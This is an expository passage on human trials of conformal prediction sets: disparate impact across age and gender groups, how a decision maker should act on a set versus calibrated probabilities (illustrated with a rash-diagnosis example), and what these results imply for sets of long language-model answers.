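The previous trials averaged their results over all cases. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, asked whether sets help equally with cases from different groups. They recruited another 600 people to identify a person's occupation from a photo or a short biography, or an actor's emotion from a voice recording. They grouped the photos by the person's apparent age, and the biographies and recordings by the person's gender.

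Some participants saw sets from a single threshold with a 90 percent coverage target, and others saw sets from a separate threshold for each group, the standard way to equalize coverage. Each group's benefit is the odds of a correct answer with sets divided by the odds without them. The table shows the largest benefit divided by the smallest, so 1 means the sets helped all groups equally.

| Task | Single threshold | Separate thresholds |
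|---|---|---|
| Photos | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices | 1.01 | 1.28 |

On all three tasks, equalizing coverage across groups widened the differences in how much the prediction sets helped. Covering a harder group as often as an easier one requires larger sets for the harder group, and larger sets are less useful. For photos, the largest gap in average set size between age groups grew from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. The estimated benefit for photos of older people fell from 1.08 to 0.91. A value below 1 would mean that the sets made people worse at those cases, but neither estimate differs significantly from 1.

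This ratio can never be below 1, so chance alone raises it, and the researchers did not test the difference between the two columns. If separate thresholds had no effect, all three tasks would still differ in this direction about one time in eight. The result is more credible than those odds alone would make it, because set size offers an explanation for it. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set sizes instead, although the harder group would then usually have lower coverage.

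### Sets and probabilities as advice

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that even an ideally rational person may not know how to act on a prediction set. With calibrated probabilities and no other information, a person can calculate the expected loss of each action and choose the action with the lowest, but a conformal set does not show which of its members are more likely.

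Suppose half of a doctor's patients with a certain rash have eczema, a third have psoriasis and a sixth have a fungal infection. A system with 95 percent coverage returns {psoriasis, fungal infection}. The doctor can prescribe a steroid cream now, which costs nothing unless the rash is fungal, when it does 10 units of harm. A laboratory test first costs 4 units in every case. The best action depends on how the doctor reads the set:

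| Reading of the set | Probability of fungal infection | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and use the usual frequencies | 17% | Cream |
| Divide 95% between the two by their usual frequencies | 32% | Cream |
| Treat the two as equally likely | 50% | Test |
| Prepare for the worse of the two | Not needed | Test |

None of these readings is correct in general. The second applies the 95 percent to this particular set, but the guarantee is an average over all sets. A doctor who had seen many earlier sets with the true diagnoses could learn how often the diagnosis is fungal when the set is this pair. That doctor would decide well, but would rely more on those frequencies than on the coverage guarantee.

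Hullman and colleagues point out that the data needed to calibrate probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of labels, which is one reason to use conformal sets instead. A calibrated probability also reflects only the information available to the model. For example, if the patient mentions that the family cat has ringworm, the doctor should not simply accept the model's 20 percent estimate.

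Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Kiyani and colleagues for cautious decision makers. Suppose a person has only the prediction set and wants the smallest loss they can ensure with probability 1−α, whatever process produced the data. For α up to one half, the best policy is to choose the action whose worst outcome over the labels in the set is least bad. In the example, that action is the test. A person with this goal needs only the set, not probabilities for the labels in it.

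This caution applies only to the labels in the set. Sets can meet an average coverage guarantee and still omit a rare disease every time it occurs. Some clinicians interviewed in an earlier study wanted to use sets to rule out dangerous conditions, which would require a coverage guarantee for each such condition.

The trials do not settle the argument, because they count every wrong label equally and so cannot show whether sets prevent the most serious mistakes. Zhang and colleagues came closest to comparing sets with calibrated probabilities when they tested people on undamaged images, for which the model's probabilities were accurate. People did better on easy images when the display included probabilities, and may have done better on hard images with the smaller conformal sets.

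### From labels to long answers

Three of the tasks involved reading text, but the answers were short labels. Participants in these trials never saw several long sampled answers, a response with its doubtful claims removed, or an answer with a stated probability of being free of errors. Any conclusion about those outputs is an inference from simpler tasks.

Sets of long answers will probably help people less than sets of labels. Five labels take a few seconds to read, while five 300-word answers take about six minutes at 250 words a minute, not counting time to check them. The correct answer is also harder to recognize, since five fluent explanations of a drug interaction can all seem plausible. In the worst case, the reader picks at random and, with 90 percent coverage and one correct answer among five, would be right 18 percent of the time. The model's single best answer could easily do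 better.

The strict version, which requires people to choose from the set, is also less attractive for text. If all five answers are wrong, the reader should be able to reject them, as a person helping KnowNo's robot can. The evidence that people choose badly when they go outside the set comes from image classification with 16 possible labels, where the only alternative was to pick another label. Someone reading text can look up a source or ask again.

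People in both trials by Cresswell and colleagues saw the correct answer after every case, so they could learn how much to trust the sets. In the first trial, they chose from the conformal set 92 to 99 percent of the time, close to its stated coverage. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback. Most participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks, and specialists might use sets differently. In a study cited by Straitouri and colleagues, physicians and nurses improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases when they used a Google tool that shows sets of possible skin conditions.

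Readers of a filtered answer don't have to choose between candidates, but they may not notice what is missing, or may trust the remaining claims more because a system has checked them. A stated probability, such as the 63 percent for the shingles answer, is closer to what a rational decision maker needs. To find out whether either helps, researchers would have to give people decisions that depend on particular claims, including some that are false or have been removed, and compare their decisions with those of people who read the unfiltered answer.
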